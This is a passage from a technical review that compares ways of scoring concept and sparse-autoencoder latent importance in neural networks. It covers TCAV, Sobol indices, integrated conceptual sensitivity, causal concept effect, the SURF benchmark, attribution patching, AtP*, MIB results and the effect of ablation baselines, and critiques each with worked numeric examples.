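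The evaluation scores the heatmap. Two of its tests, faithfulness correlation and pixel flipping, are pixel versions of μFidelity and deletion, and a third, SaCo, checks whether more salient groups of pixels have larger effects. Although these tests are similar, they gave conflicting results on how strongly the patch scores should act on the heatmap. On ImageNet validation images, strengthening their effect by raising a base parameter from 5 to 20 improved SaCo from 0.384 to 0.426 and faithfulness correlation from 0.352 to 0.360, but worsened pixel flipping from 8.139 to 8.515 (lower is better).

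Even an excellent heatmap would be weak evidence that the method ranks latents correctly, because the right-hand side of the formula contains only the sum of the latents. Two dictionaries with the same reconstruction give every patch the same score, however differently they divide the activation into latents.

None of these studies applies TCAV, Sobol indices and gradient-based scores to the same SAE dictionary. This would be feasible at some layers. One of the ImageNet SAEs in the gating paper has 49,152 latents, but on average only 10 are active per patch. Its transformer, CLIP ViT-B/32, divides an image into 49 patches, so a typical image has at most about 490 active latent-patch pairs. Ablating each pair takes about 490 runs, and computing Sobol indices with 32 rows of masks takes about 15,700. In the later layers, where more than 1,000 latents are active per patch, the comparison would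 need over a hundred times as many runs.

### Is the concept really gone?

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) reject deletion tests altogether. Of the six such tests they list from earlier work, four remove concepts from the pixels, one from the model's weights and one, CRAFT's, from the coefficients. The tests also differ in what they replace the concept with and in whether they record accuracy or a logit, so results from different papers are hard to compare.

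Their first objection is that nobody knows of a baseline that removes a concept entirely and leaves every other concept untouched. Suppose the directions for tyre and asphalt have unit length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, and both coefficients are 5. The activation then measures 9 along each direction, 5 from the concept itself and 4 from the overlap with the other. Setting the tyre coefficient to zero leaves 4 along the tyre direction and cuts the asphalt direction from 9 to 5. If later layers use these directions, the edit has removed only part of the tyre concept and also some of the asphalt concept. Kumar and Ahuja consider averaging over the feature's possible values more accurate, but this requires estimating expectations in many dimensions, which takes a lot of computation.

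They also raise the problem already noted for occlusion and Sobol indices, that an edited activation may be unlike any the model produces from real images. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on undesirable features. An explanation based on those inputs would have missed the features the model used on real ones.

Both objections come from research on attribution to input features. Kumar and Ahuja argue that they also apply to concepts, but do not measure how much either one distorts a ranking of concepts. The second objection should matter less the closer the edit is to the output. Kumar and Ahuja measure faithfulness at the penultimate layer, which is separated from the logits only by a linear map. That map applies the same weights to unfamiliar activations as to familiar ones. The objection is much stronger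 against ACE's experiment, where the whole network had to process edited images, and against the results for early blocks of the ResNet-50.

In the 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues measure how far intact reconstructions lie from the nearest real activation. Repeating this measurement after each deletion would show how unusual the edited activations are, and at what point on the curve they stop resembling real ones.

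### Scores that share the test's definition

Removal tests also favour scores that are defined by removal. When concepts are set to zero one at a time (m = 1), C-μFidelity compares each concept's score with the resulting fall in output. Occlusion scores are equal to this fall, so they get a perfect correlation in any layer of any network, even one with random weights. Larger sets make the test informative, because they show whether the falls from removing single concepts predict the fall from removing several together.

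CRAFT's comparison has a milder form of this problem. The test sets concept coefficients to zero. Sobol indices come from a similar operation, masking coefficients towards zero, while TCAV comes from infinitesimal steps. TCAV would do better on a test that added a tiny amount of each concept to every image in a class and counted how often the class score rose. CRAFT's result is good evidence that Sobol indices predict the effect of removal better than TCAV does, but much weaker evidence that they describe the model better in general.

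But sometimes people want to predict the effect of removal itself. Suppose engineers find that their van classifier relies on asphalt and plan to set the asphalt coefficient to zero whenever the model runs. The deployed model will then use the edited activations, however unusual they are. A removal test with the same layer, dictionary and zero baseline measures what the engineers need to know, and a score that shares the test's definition has an advantage. If they decide to replace the coefficient with its average instead, they need to repeat the test with that baseline. Researchers who ablate parts of language models also have to choose between zero and the mean.

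This defence doesn't address whether the classifier relied on asphalt in a particular photograph. That depends on how the model would respond to the same van on grass, and setting the asphalt coefficient to zero may produce a very different activation from the one that image would. Kumar and Ahuja leave deletion tests out of their benchmark and propose a measure that edits nothing. Excluding these tests seems too strict for planned edits, where the test and the intervention are the same. But for explaining ordinary predictions, a good deletion curve is weak evidence unless the same score succeeds on models where the right answer is known in advance.

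## Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows in advance how much a trained network relies on a concept such as stripes or asphalt, so there is usually nothing to check an importance score against. For sparse autoencoders, nobody knows which latents a good dictionary should contain. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting trade-off. Researchers can use toy models or board games such as chess, where they know the features beforehand, but the results may not carry over to realistic tasks. Or they can use a realistic task whose circuit someone has already worked out, but this limits them to a few tasks and small models such as GPT-2 Small.

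Venhoff and colleagues try to extend such tests to larger models by computing approximate feature directions from labelled prompts and comparing SAEs with them. They choose where in the model to do this with a variant of attribution patching that averages the gradients on two contrasting prompts. Their framework is meant to test dictionaries, and using it to test gradient scores would be circular because it already relies on a gradient score to choose those locations.

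Researchers have tested importance scores with images built so that they can change one property without changing anything else, or with a layer simple enough that its weights are the correct scores.

### A network that ignores colour

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on noisy black images that each contained a red or green bar. The task was to classify the bar as horizontal or vertical, and colour was independent of orientation. The network classified every test image correctly. Changing only the bar's colour moved the predicted probability by 0.0011 on average, so the correct importance for colour is practically zero.

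They then computed TCAV scores for colour and orientation. The orientation scores were significant in all three layers, as they should be, but the colour scores were also significant in two of them.

A linear classifier could tell red from green perfectly from the network's activations in all three layers, probably because colour is easy to read from the pixels and nothing in training rewarded the network for discarding it. But the network's output can have a non-zero slope along a direction that separates red from green even when colour has no effect on the output.

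Suppose a layer has two coordinates. Colour sets the first to −1 or 1, orientation sets the second to −1 or 1, and the class score rises by 5 for each unit of the second coordinate. A linear classifier trained to recognise colour might find the direction v = (0.995, 0.1), which separates the colours perfectly because the first coordinate always outweighs the second. The class score's slope along v is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 on every image, so colour gets the maximum TCAV score of 1. But recolouring a bar doesn't change the class score, which depends only on the second coordinate.

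With a slightly different set of training pictures, the classifier might produce (0.995, −0.1) instead, and the TCAV score would drop to 0. Schrouff and colleagues observed this kind of instability when they resampled the pictures. Irrelevant concepts typically scored either 0 or 1, not near the 0.5 that would indicate no relation. An irrelevant concept passes the significance test if most runs happen to give the same sign.

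### Integrating the slope

Schrouff and colleagues propose a score that combines TCAV with integrated gradients, called Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS). For an activation a, a baseline a′ and a concept direction v of unit length, it is

ICS = [(a − a′) · v] × (average slope along v on the straight path from a′ to a).

The output here is a probability instead of a logit. The global score is the average of the ICS values over images, with each value's sign and size kept.

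For the last layer of a two-class model with weights w, they derive a simple formula. If the baseline is the nearest activation at which the model is undecided, then

ICS = cos²(v, w) × (p − 0.5),

where p is the predicted probability and cos(v, w) is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In the example with two coordinates, w points along the second one, so the cosine is 0.1 and colour scores at most 0.005. A direction that matched w exactly would score up to 0.5. TCAV uses only the sign of the cosine and gives both directions a score of 1.

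With the baseline a − λv, which subtracts an amount λ of the concept, ICS equals the resulting fall in probability. This is concept occlusion, except that the user has to choose λ. Schrouff and colleagues warn that a small λ makes every score small, while a large λ can make every direction look relevant.

The comparison of ICS with TCAV used a second network, trained to predict colour. Each concept's score in the network that didn't need it was subtracted from its score in the network that did. Ideally, this difference would be 0.5 for TCAV (a score of 1 in the network that needed the concept and 0.5 in the other) and as far above zero as possible for ICS.

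The test covered two concepts in three layers. In five of the six cases, the 95% interval for TCAV ran from 0 to 1, and in the sixth the difference was 0. With a black image as the baseline, the median for ICS was between 0.33 and 0.56, and no interval included 0.

This is strong evidence against counting signs, but weaker evidence that integration is needed. ICS keeps the size of the slope and averages it along a path, while TCAV does neither. The slopes for colour were already smaller than those for orientation before integration, so a plain average of slopes, as in ICE, might also have done much better than TCAV.

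ICS also did less well in the early layers of a large network. Schrouff and colleagues repeated the test on photographs of scenes with objects pasted into them, using one ResNet50 that recognised the objects and another that recognised the scenes. For the six concepts they report, the ICS difference ranged from 0.73 to 0.92 in the last layer but from −0.03 to 0.25 in the earliest layer, where five of the six intervals included zero.

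They suspect there are too few concept pictures to find a reliable direction in a layer with so many dimensions. When they reduced the number of pictures per dimension from 30 to 0.1 on the bars, the difference fell from 45% to 15%. The squared cosine makes this worse in the last layer, because a direction with a cosine of 0.3 to the right one keeps only 9% of the score. A low ICS can therefore mean that the concept is unimportant or that the direction is poor.

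For the basketball class, ICS gave a different ranking from ACE. On EfficientNet-B3, ICS ranked the ball first, then the hoop, then the floor and the jersey, while TCAV gave all four the maximum score. This doesn't show that ACE was wrong about jerseys, because ACE explained another network and found its own concepts, and nobody knows the right ranking for either network.

### The causal concept effect

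The bars come from Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. They define the importance of a concept C as the average change in the output f when someone adds the concept to an image I and leaves everything else alone:

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

For the bars, the true effect of colour on the network's output is easy to compute. One redraws each image in the other colour, runs the network on both versions and averages the difference in output. This requires no concept direction.

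Unlike Schrouff and colleagues, Goyal and colleagues made colour a clue to orientation. They varied the share of red bars in each class and trained a separate network on each version of the data. The table compares the true effect with TCAV and with the difference in average output between red and green images, which measures association.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Plain difference | TCAV |
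|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column gives shares of images, so subtracting the true effect from its numbers wouldn't give an error. TCAV can still be judged on whether it orders the networks correctly, and apart from one tie, it does. But the plain difference gives the same order without accounting for why the network's output differs. TCAV may have ranked the networks correctly only because those trained on more biased data also relied more on colour.

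Another of their networks helps distinguish between the two explanations. In its training data, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red, but with enough data the network learned to ignore colour. The true effect of colour was zero, yet the TCAV score was 1.0, higher than for the network with an effect of 0.39. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class was probably responsible. If most red examples are also horizontal, a classifier trained to recognise red may partly learn to recognise horizontal bars, which would increase the second coordinate of v in the earlier example.

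Goyal and colleagues' account can't be complete, because Schrouff and colleagues found the same failure with no correlation. The two papers also seem to disagree about balanced data. Goyal and colleagues report a TCAV score of zero there and take it to mean that colour is unimportant, but an irrelevant concept should score 0.5. They may have set the score to zero after a failed significance test, or obtained one of the two extreme values that Schrouff and colleagues found for irrelevant concepts.

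Nobody can redraw the scene in an ordinary photograph with only one concept changed. Goyal and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder, a network that generates images, to produce pairs that differ only in the concept. On the four bar datasets in the table, the estimates were 0.02, 0.44, 0.49 and 0.59, all within 0.05 of the true effect. A variant that started from real images and generated only the changed version estimated 0.04 for the network with a true effect of 0.39. It is hard to predict how accurate the estimates would be on photographs, where the generator may have learned to change correlated concepts together.

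CaCE also measures something slightly different from the scores for directions, because it changes the image, and that change can reach the output through any part of the network. Concept occlusion changes one direction in one layer. Schrouff and colleagues found that they could flip an activation to the other side of the concept classifier and then find an image that produced the flipped activation, looked identical to the original and received the same prediction. Moving an activation along the "colour" direction therefore need not correspond to changing the colour of anything, so a score that is correct for the direction can still be wrong about the concept.

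Neither paper tested Sobol indices or SAE latents, though the bars could be used to test both. Someone could extract a dictionary from the network that ignores colour, find the directions that respond to colour, and check which scoring methods give those directions a score of zero.

### Predicting the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja, who reject deletion tests, use the explanation itself to predict what the model will output. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), applies to the final layer, where each class score is a weighted sum. An explanation provides concept directions and importance scores for every class. SURF multiplies the amount of each concept in the image by its importance and adds up the results:

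predicted score for class c = Σ_k α_{c,k} p_{c,k} (plus the model's bias),

where p_{c,k} is the amount of concept k for class c and α_{c,k} is its importance.

It then compares the predicted scores with the real ones for all classes. The logit error is the average absolute difference. The probability error converts both sets of scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, so it runs from 0 to 1. For example, if the model gives "van" 0.9 and "truck" 0.1 and the explanation predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.3.

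Kumar and Ahuja keep the prediction this simple because a reader has to connect the explanation to the output. Earlier measures put more computation between them. ICE's measure runs the original classifier on the reconstruction. ConceptSHAP's uses the trained network from its completeness score. That network has about a million parameters here, and it can fail or succeed for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

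To check the measures, they built an explanation that must be perfect. For each class, they used the direction of the classifier's weight vector as the only concept and the vector's length as the importance, which reproduces the final layer exactly. They then replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, and then replaced the directions too. The table shows the probability errors, averaged over ten runs, for a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the 101 classes of Caltech-101.

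| Explanation | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own weights | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 0.882 | 0.125 | 0.883 |

ICE's measure still gave the explanation a perfect score when the importances were random, because it never uses them. ConceptSHAP's measure doesn't use them either, and it gave the fully random explanation the best score of the three. (The figures are for the version trained as in the original paper.) So neither measure can provide evidence about importance scores, however good the dictionary is.

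SURF passes, but the check is less demanding than it looks. With random importances, the explanation still picked the same top class as the model on 97.5% of images, compared with 1.3% when the directions were random too. The probability errors in the two cases were close, at 0.862 and 0.883, so they barely reflect this difference.

The size of the importances probably explains much of the error. Suppose the model gives one of 101 classes a score of 7 and the rest 0, so the top class has a probability of 0.92. Halving every importance leaves all rankings unchanged, but it lowers the top score to 3.5 and its probability to 0.25, which raises the error from 0 to 0.67.

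The check also had only one concept per class, so there was no ranking of concepts within a class to get wrong. Randomising the importances only changed how strongly each class counted relative to the others. The check therefore doesn't show how well SURF detects a bad ranking of tyres, asphalt and lettering for "police van".

### The Caltech-101 benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven existing methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. The less familiar methods were CDISCO, which finds directions by singular value decomposition, and MCD and HU-MCD, which treat a concept as a subspace with several directions. The supplement describes how they set the importances.

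| Method | Source of importances | Probability error | Same top class as model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Gradients | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | Shapley values | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | Sobol indices | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | TCAV | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | Classifier's weights | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | Classifier's weights | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| SAE | Not stated | 0.195 | 99.2% |

The paper concludes that none of the methods is faithful. Even the best one, the SAE, puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes.

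For the SAE, Kumar and Ahuja report 505 latents, the same total as five for each of 101 classes, and allow five to be active at each position in the image. They don't say how they computed the latents' importances, although SURF needs an importance for every latent and class. A natural choice would be the dot product of the latent's direction with the class's weights, which they use for MCD. The predicted scores would then exactly equal the classifier's outputs on the SAE's reconstruction. The error of 0.195 would measure only reconstruction, and the benchmark would not test whether any importance score for SAE latents works.

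The ranking of the methods also depends on the network and the measure. On VGG11, an older image classifier, the SAE's probability error rose to 0.567, just below ICE's 0.616, but ICE predicted the model's top class on 93.7% of images and the SAE on 62.4%.

### Does the benchmark fault the scores?

A Sobol index measures a share of variance, but SURF uses it as the number of points that one unit of the concept adds to the class score. CRAFT's 0.878 is therefore weaker evidence against Sobol indices than it appears.

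Suppose an image has coefficients of 2 and 1 for two concepts, each worth 3 points per unit. Their contributions are 6 and 3, so the class score is 9. By the formula for a linear layer, their Sobol indices are 36/45 = 0.8 and 9/45 = 0.2. SURF predicts 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.8 instead of 9, even though the indices rank the contributions correctly. Part of the error arises because the indices already reflect the coefficients, and SURF multiplies by the coefficients again.

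One could first take the square root of each index and divide it by the coefficient. This gives 0.447 for both concepts, which correctly makes them equal per unit and leaves only the overall scale to fit, but the sign is still missing. The sign matters for SURF because a classifier must often lower the scores of wrong classes. CRAFT's coefficients and Sobol indices are never negative, so no combination of concepts can lower a predicted class score below the bias.

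The dictionaries are another source of error. SURF needs a score for all 101 classes on every image. ICE and CRAFT build a separate dictionary for each class, so a photograph of a piano also has to be described with concepts extracted from photographs of, say, a crab. Kumar and Ahuja name this as a main reason for the large errors, along with most methods not being designed to reproduce the logits. Someone who uses CRAFT to explain why the model answered "piano" doesn't need the crab concepts. An SAE has an advantage in this test because all classes share one dictionary, regardless of how good its importance scores are.

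Kumar and Ahuja are right that showing an explanation as a list of concepts with numbers encourages people to treat the numbers as weights. CRAFT's users should know that its numbers fail badly when used that way. But the benchmark changes the dictionary and the importance score at the same time, so it doesn't show that Sobol indices put concepts in the wrong order. Applying every score to the same dictionary, with a scale fitted for each score, would test the scores themselves.

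SURF gives reason to distrust some earlier comparisons of whole methods. HU-MCD's developers had claimed, based on a deletion test, that it was more faithful than MCD. Kumar and Ahuja found this only when both methods extracted few concepts. With more concepts, MCD was more faithful.

SURF works only in the final layer, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge, where the classifier's weights already give each concept's exact contribution. In earlier layers, where concepts interact, no fixed set of weights can serve as the perfect explanation. For a latent deep inside a language model, the closest thing to a known answer is the measured effect of ablating it.

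## Do gradient scores match measured ablations?

Attribution patching and integrated gradients estimate the indirect effect, so researchers can check the estimates by measuring that effect. They have checked thousands of components this way, though more often attention heads, neurons and the connections between them than SAE latents.

### Early results from 2023 and 2024

Syed and colleagues scored edges, the connections through which one attention head or feedforward block passes its output to a later one. They used a task in which a small model completes Python docstrings, and compared each edge's attribution patching score with the measured effect of patching that edge. The scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in the measured effects (R² = 0.27).

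To find out why, they took an edge with a badly wrong estimate and gradually moved its activation from its value on the original prompt to its value on the contrasting one. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the slope at the starting point overstated the full change. Other outliers behaved the same way. Averaging the slopes at the two ends of the path would partly correct this, which is why Venhoff and colleagues do it. They cite evidence that the average does about as well as integrated gradients when the prompts differ in one small respect.

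Syed and colleagues also fitted a line with a slope of 0.531, which doesn't support their conclusion that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope of a least-squares line is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.53 implies that the estimates and measurements had almost the same spread. The estimates were noisy, but not twice too large overall.

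Yet the same scores were good at recovering circuits. Other researchers had already identified by hand the edges that matter for three tasks. Syed and colleagues ranked all edges by attribution score and checked how well the ranking separated these edges from the rest. On two of the three tasks, the ranking did better than ACDC, an automated method that prunes edges by activation patching and takes far more compute.

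Both results can hold because recovering a circuit only requires its edges to rank above the others. Suppose three circuit edges have measured effects of 1, 2 and 3, and three other edges have none. If the estimates are 12, 1 and 1 for the circuit edges and 0 for the rest, R² is 0.01 because one estimate is far too large, but all three circuit edges still rank first.

Beating ACDC also doesn't show that attribution patching would beat ranking all edges by their individually measured effects, because ACDC prunes edges recursively instead. The test compared both methods with circuits that people had found, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect. On the docstring task, running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching had kept worked better than attribution patching alone, so the gradients were most useful as a first filter.

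For SAE latents, the early evidence was more encouraging. Marks and colleagues compared estimated and measured effects for latents and reconstruction errors in Pythia-70M, using 30 sentences like the one about the athlete and the managers. Attribution patching was accurate in most of the model, but its estimates were too small in the first feedforward block and the early layers of the residual stream. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there. Readers have to judge the improvement from scatter plots, because the paper gives no correlations or error figures.

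It makes sense that the errors occur early in the network, because a change there passes through more attention and feedforward blocks before it reaches the output, and each block can make the response nonlinear. The SAE on the first feedforward block also has far fewer active latents than those on later blocks, so each latent probably makes up more of the activation, and replacing it changes the activation more.

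### AtP* and its two repairs

Kramár and colleagues studied neurons and parts of attention heads in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They found two ways attribution patching misses important components, and their method, AtP*, fixes both.

One problem is saturated attention, described earlier. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens, and patching its query lowers one token's score from 5 above the other's to 5 below. The attention weight on that token falls from 0.993 to 0.007, but the slope at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.07. AtP* recalculates the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

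The other problem is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the metric by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the effect through later layers by 10%, the estimate becomes 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value. AtP* therefore uses GradDrop, which recomputes the gradient for each layer with the paths through that layer blocked, then averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer responsible for the −4.95 gives an estimate of 5, so the component no longer looks unimportant. GradDrop takes up to one extra backward pass per layer.

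Kramár and colleagues checked this explanation on the three neurons whose ranks GradDrop corrected most. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with the explanation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different paths through later layers.

On a prompt about cities and countries, recalculating attention produced most of the improvement for attention components in Pythia-12B. GradDrop helped less on whole datasets, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for neurons on a dataset.

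The AtP* paper measures how much compute it takes to find the components with the largest effects, so its results show how well the scores rank components but not whether the sizes are right. It also doesn't test SAE latents. Its attention fix would probably help latents less, because it applies only when a query or key is patched directly. A latent in the residual stream affects the queries and keys of every later layer, and AtP* still uses the ordinary gradient to estimate those effects.

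### Integrated gradients on the MIB benchmark

These early studies used different tasks and measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark with four language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each method scores the edges of a model, and the top-scoring edges form circuits of ten sizes. The benchmark replaces everything outside a circuit with values from a contrasting prompt and measures how much of the metric remains, on the same 0-to-1 scale that Marks and colleagues used.

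The table shows the average distance from 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. Random circuits score about 0.7. One version of integrated gradients moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other in five steps. The second version moves the activations of one layer at a time, as Marks and colleagues do. In the first task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model must complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with the right name.

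| Task and model | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, inputs | Integrated gradients, activations | Measured edge effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | – |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
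| Simple multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Simple multiple choice, Gemma-2 2B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | – |
| Simple multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | – |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | – |
| Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | – |
| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | – |

Integrated gradients made a large difference for Qwen on IOI but little in most other cases. On the three multiple-choice tasks with Llama, the largest model, plain attribution patching matched or beat both versions of integrated gradients. Mueller and colleagues still rate the input version best overall, after also considering a second measure that gives higher scores to circuits with high performance. When they scored nodes instead of edges, which is closer to scoring latents, integrated gradients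 improved the result in 10 of the 11 cases.

In the last column, measured effects gave far worse circuits on Qwen than the estimates did, so approximation error can't be the only problem. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples when measuring effects because the method is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that the effects of removing edges separately may not predict the effect of removing many together, as with the police logo and the blue light.

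Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a model trained to contain a known circuit, where guessing which edges belong to the circuit would score 0.5. Attribution patching scored 0.73, random scores gave 0.44 and measured effects gave 0.28. The last result is oddly far below chance, so these runs are weak evidence against measuring effects directly.

### Second-order corrections

*When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes adding the quadratic (curvature) term that attribution patching leaves out. In the "teacher" example, the estimate was 2.4 and the measured effect was 2. If the second derivative were −0.05, the correction would be ½ × 4² × (−0.05) = −0.4, which would remove the error.

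The paper tests this mainly on attention heads. It reports the average error for the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. The table shows some of the results. The five-step version splits the path to the replacement value into five parts and corrects the estimate on each.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
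|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |

On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error because the replacement values are so far from the original ones that a parabola fitted at the starting point overshoots. Using five steps fixed the overshoot, but the error was still only slightly below that of attribution patching.

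Curvature does not easily explain the remaining errors. For a single head, integrated gradients and the multi-step correction should both approach the measured effect as the number of steps grows. On Gemma, both end up with errors near 41%, and on Pythia-410M, integrated gradients still had an error of 18.8% at about 40 steps. The metric may change too abruptly along the path for this many steps to capture, or the estimates and measurements may not use exactly the same replacement.

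Attribution patching matches measured effects much more closely for SAE latents. The paper tested SAEs with 24,576 latents on IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small and found correlations of 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9. The correction reduced the average error by a further 82% and 86%, respectively.

Step size probably explains much of the difference from attention heads. Replacing one latent among many usually changes the activation less than replacing a head's whole output. The slope term grows in proportion to the step and the curvature term with its square, so gradient scores, which ignore curvature, are more accurate for small steps. If a step of 1 has a slope term of 1 and a curvature term of 0.2, ignoring curvature causes an error of about 20%. For a step of 0.1, the terms are 0.1 and 0.002, and the error is about 2%.

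These correlations come from one small model and one task, and neither layer is among the earliest, where Marks and colleagues found the largest errors. A few latents with large effects can also produce a correlation near 1 even if the estimates for the rest are in the wrong order. The comparison included every latent with an effect above 0.00000001, so most of them may have had almost no effect. Still, attribution patching seems accurate enough to find the most important latents in the middle or later layers of a model like this.

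The paper also found that, for neurons, the curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). It concludes that repairs to the first nonlinear step, such as the one in AtP*, miss most of the error. But it left AtP* out of its comparison, so it doesn't show that AtP* does worse in practice.

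One attention head in GPT-2 Small had a measured effect of 0.765 on the IOI task, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Across all heads, though, the correction barely changed how well the estimated ranking agreed with the measured one.

To decide which heads need correcting, the paper divides the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate. For this head the ratio is 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the heads and neurons it flagged had errors that large. The ratio includes the correction, so anyone who has computed it for a head can correct that head with no extra compute. The paper's claim that correcting only flagged heads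 achieves 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute must therefore leave out the compute used to flag them.

According to the paper, a single correction takes two backward passes for each head and prompt, and the five-step version takes ten. Measuring the head's effect gives the exact answer in one forward pass, which is less work than one backward pass. Corrections may help diagnose where gradients fail, but for a short list of candidates it seems better to measure the effects, as Kramár and colleagues do.

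### The measured effect depends on the baseline

All these comparisons treat the measured effect as the truth, but that effect depends on the baseline. In the MIB benchmark, circuits for GPT-2 on IOI scored 0.03 (lower is better) when attribution patching used values from a contrasting prompt and 0.29 when it used averages. For Gemma, the scores were 0.06 and 0.25. Mueller and colleagues expected this because their test also replaces activations with values from the contrasting prompt. Like the removal tests in vision, it favours importance scores computed with the same baseline.

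A small 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B found a more striking disagreement for an SAE latent in layer 12 that responds when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. To find out which attention head in that layer drives the latent, the experimenter ablated the heads one at a time and measured the latent's activation. Setting head 3's output to zero lowered the activation by 57%, which suggests that this head drives the latent. Replacing the same output with its average raised the activation by 7%. No head changed the activation by more than about 14% under mean ablation, so this method identified no driver.

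The choice of baseline can therefore decide whether a circuit seems to exist, though one latent in one layer of one model isn't enough to tell how often the two baselines disagree. Neither the fall of 57% nor the rise of 7% came from a gradient. A perfect gradient approximation would have reproduced both, so researchers would still have had to choose a baseline.

The experimenter trusted mean ablation more than zero ablation, because a head's output is never exactly zero in training. But every test sequence contained a repeated token, and the average came from these same sequences. Mean ablation therefore leaves in place any part of head 3's output that is the same in all of them, however much that part contributes to the latent. It tests whether the head's variation around its average matters, but it can't rule out that the head drives the latent in every sequence. Comparing with sequences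 that have no repetition would test this more directly.

Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution using values it takes on real prompts, rather than zero or the average. This avoids the most artificial activations, but someone still has to choose the prompt. They note that even with a fixed prompt pair, a component that contributed a lot in the original run can have a small measured effect because later components compensate for the change.

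The baseline also affects how accurate the gradient scores are. For GPT-2 on IOI, *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports a median error of 13.2% when the replacement is zero and 4.9% when it comes from another prompt. For Pythia-410M, the error is lower with zero (9.4%) than with another prompt (13.3%). Someone who has checked attribution patching against one kind of ablation therefore needs to check it again before using it to predict another.

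## Do the scores pick latents that work in later interventions?

People who score latents often plan to use them later, for instance to suppress an answer or make a model write about a topic. They may ablate the latents or steer with them, which means adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activations. Yet many choose latents by looking at which texts activate them, or at how their activations vary with the behaviour of interest, without computing a gradient or running an ablation.

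### Scores that use only activations

Suppose researchers run a model on many prompts and record the activation z of one latent together with a target Y, such as whether the text is about sport. Three common scores are:

- the correlation between z and Y
- the class-mean difference, which is the average of z on texts about sport minus its average on other texts
- the coefficient of a linear probe, which is the slope of the regression line that predicts Y from z, β = cov(z, Y) / Var(z).

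For a single latent, these scores contain much the same information, because the probe coefficient is a rescaled correlation and also a rescaled class-mean difference. Calculating them doesn't involve changing the latent, so they don't measure what a change would do. A latent could respond to every text about sport and still have no effect on whether the model writes about sport.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested rankings of this kind across several steering methods and tasks, and found that picking the highest-scoring latents did not work best. One likely reason is that SAEs often split a concept among several latents. Latents whose directions were similar to a probe's direction steered about equally well, so a short list of top latents can leave out others that are just as useful.

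### GradSAE

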